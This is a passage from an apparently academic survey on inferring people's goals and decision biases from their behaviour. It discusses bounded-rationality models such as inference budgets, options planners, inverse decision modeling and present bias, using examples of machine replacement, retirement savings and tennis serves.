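A known payment shows which is right. Paying the owner 1 for each worn machine he replaces raises the product to 98 if the price is 1 and to 59 if it is 2. However, a model of hidden tastes with a noise scale of 1 or 2 makes the same two predictions, so the payment shows how strongly he responds to rewards but not why he errs.

Changing the mix of machines would help to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the owner takes over a fleet in which three quarters of the machines are worn. If hidden tastes explain his choices, he still replaces 80% of worn machines and 10% of good ones. If he is inattentive, he now expects most machines to be worn and is more inclined to replace any machine. At a price of 1, he replaces 94% of worn machines and 31% of good ones. He must know that the mix has changed, though, or the two explanations again predict the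 same behaviour.

### Limits on calculation

Some people know what they want and what the facts are but stop calculating too early. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) represents this with an inference budget, which sets how long a person runs a step-by-step calculation, and estimates the budget together with the person's goal. In the usual softmax model, the person instead calculates perfectly and then adds the same amount of noise to every decision.

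The machine's owner could plan by repeating the soft Bellman calculation, starting from a guess that the future is worth nothing. Suppose the rewards are those from the example of unreliable machines. With no rounds of calculation, he considers only the present and replaces 38% of worn machines. After one round he replaces 91%, after two rounds 69%, and further rounds bring him closer to the optimal 80%. He replaces too many after one round because he overlooks how useful it would be to replace a worn machine next period, and so exaggerates the harm of having one then.

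A researcher who doesn't know the rewards cannot tell from one owner's usual behaviour how many rounds the owner calculates, because each number would fit the behaviour under different rewards. The owner's last decision before closing his business is an easier problem, and it reveals his rewards however many rounds he calculates. Once the researcher knows the rewards, the owner's choices when the closing date is far away show how many rounds he calculates.

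Jacob and colleagues tested their models on three tasks: inferring where people were going from their routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. Their models matched or outperformed softmax models. The estimated budgets also correlated with measures of players' skill, their partners' skill and task difficulty. This supports interpreting the budgets as measures of how much people calculate, because if they only compensated for errors in the model, there would be no obvious reason for better players to have higher ones. But skilled players may also know more, and if a model doesn't account for knowledge, its effects could be wrongly attributed to extra calculation.

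People can save effort by combining familiar routines instead of planning every step, as the taxi driver does when he goes by way of his workplace. Cundy and Filan built a planner that chooses among such routines as well as single actions. An observer sees only the actions, so the method has to consider every way of dividing them into routines. The number of ways can grow exponentially, which makes large problems difficult.

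The researchers tested the method on Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links between Wikipedia articles to reach a target article. With routines included, the method predicted the target much better than standard Bayesian IRL did. This test is more informative than one on future clicks alone, because the researchers knew each player's goal and could check whether the method had inferred it correctly.

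### Fixing the reward to measure the limits

Some researchers are less interested in what people want than in how their decisions depart from rationality. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, point out that a hospital could not learn from a reward function whether a doctor is too optimistic or too slow to change course. They divide a model's parameters into those the researcher fixes as a standard and those the researcher estimates from data. The researcher has to fix some parameters because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, one can infer nothing about the reward from behaviour without making assumptions about the planner.

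In their main example, inverse bounded rational control, the agent maximises expected reward minus separate penalties for departing from a default way of acting, a prior view of how the environment works, and a default way of turning observations into beliefs. The weights on these penalties describe the agent's limits.

A simpler version fixes the machine owner's reward and estimates only his noise scale. If his accounts show that running a worn machine costs 7.17 per period and replacing one costs 8.14, twice the costs in the earlier subsidy example, then his usual choices imply a noise scale of 2 instead of 1. He responds half as strongly to money as the earlier calculation assumed. This conclusion holds only if the accounts include everything he cares about. Likewise, a doctor who orders few tests may seem inflexible if the standard used to judge her leaves out the patients' discomfort.

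Experimenters can set the reward themselves. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, studied a task in which an animal moves through a virtual world to catch a briefly visible firefly and earns a reward if it stops close enough to the firefly's position. They assume that the animal acts optimally according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong, and they estimate that model. In tests with simulated agents, they recovered the true parameters within the precision the data allowed. They warn that fitting the model to a real animal would not prove that the animal's behaviour belongs to the class of models they considered.

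The experimenter controls the prize but not how tiresome the animal finds moving. An animal that stops short may do so because it dislikes moving or because it overestimates its speed. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter could vary the prize, which changes how much effort is worthwhile, and separately give the animal clearer information about its speed.

Researchers can also ask human subjects directly what they believe. If the machine's owner says that replacements work 70% of the time, his answer supports the estimate from his choices. It may still differ from the belief he acts on, especially if he has never put a number on it before. Laboratory work has also found false beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite Mu and colleagues (2025), who traced subjects' suboptimal choices to beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule.

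### What estimated biases have added to economics

Behavioural economists have estimated biases for decades, partly because the direction of an effect often does not distinguish their models from the standard one. DellaVigna (2018), in *Structural Behavioral Economics*, illustrates this with a study by Madrian and Shea (2001). About 45% of employees joined a retirement savings plan when they had to sign up, compared with about 90% when they were enrolled unless they opted out. The standard model also predicts that fewer people join if joining takes effort, so the study is evidence against that model only if it cannot explain such a large difference.

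DellaVigna considers a 30-year-old worker on an average salary who would save 6 dollars a day and whose employer would add 3. If she discounts the future consistently, she signs up at once unless she finds the paperwork as unpleasant as losing 13,835 dollars. The paperwork takes perhaps a couple of hours, so the standard model fails by a wide margin.

Now suppose she gives every later day 80% of the weight of today. If she foresees that she will be equally reluctant tomorrow, the bias explains only a short delay. DellaVigna's formula implies at most about nine days when the paperwork is as unpleasant as losing 100 dollars. But if she is naive, she expects that if she doesn't sign up today, she will tomorrow. His equations then imply that she keeps postponing whenever the paperwork is more unpleasant than losing about 6 dollars. The size of the effect is therefore evidence for present bias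 combined with naivety, not for present bias alone.

The same example shows that such estimates can be fragile. The threshold is 6 dollars if "the present" lasts a day. If it lasts 30 days, putting off the paperwork for one period loses 30 times as much in savings, and the threshold rises to about 176 dollars. DellaVigna lists the length of a period among the choices that need care when estimating present bias. Another is whether the rewards are money or consumption, since someone who receives money today need not spend it today.

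He also warns that estimates depend on parameters that are of no interest in themselves, such as how quickly effort becomes more unpleasant as people do more of it. Confidence intervals for a policy's effect on welfare do not allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. He nevertheless thinks estimation is useful for policy, because a nudge that changes behaviour as intended can still make people worse off. Experimenters have an advantage because they can add treatments that put a price on the quantity they want to measure, instead of inferring it from data collected for another purpose.

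### Are these models harder to refute?

Critics object that each new bias gives a model another way to fit the data, and they are right if the researcher adds only the bias. A model with two unknown rewards already fits the machine owner's choices perfectly, so also leaving the owner's discount factor, beliefs or habits unknown only widens the range of rewards that fit.

A model that allows mistaken beliefs can be easier to refute than one that rules them out, if the researcher restricts other parts of the model in exchange. Suppose the owner's rewards are known and the only unknown is how reliable he thinks new machines are. The model then implies that if he replaces 73% of worn machines, he replaces 7% of good ones. If he replaces 10% of good ones instead, no belief about reliability fits his behaviour. An optimising model that rules out mistakes but leaves rewards unrestricted would fit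 either pair of frequencies.

The tennis models have a similar advantage over the flexible description. For Federer serving to Nadal, the short-sighted model of planning for the point has 11 fewer parameters than the flexible description and fits almost as well, with a log-likelihood of −3,783.8 compared with −3,779.1. The Akaike criterion in effect subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter, so the simpler model scores better. The model of planning for the whole game has as many parameters as the short-sighted model but a log-likelihood of only −3,817.3, so flexibility cannot explain why the short-sighted model fits so much better.

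Prediction on unseen data is a stricter test. DellaVigna describes a case where a behavioural model and a standard one fitted the original data about equally well, but their predictions on other data clearly distinguished them. He adds that behavioural economists seldom use such tests.

The new data must be able to distinguish the models, and more records of the commuter's usual journey would not. Jacob and colleagues' models were sometimes only as accurate as the softmax models, and in those cases accuracy gives no reason to prefer limited calculation to random error as an explanation. The choice of model can still affect which goal a researcher infers, so the better test is to observe people whose goals are already known, as Cundy and Filan did with Wikispeedia.
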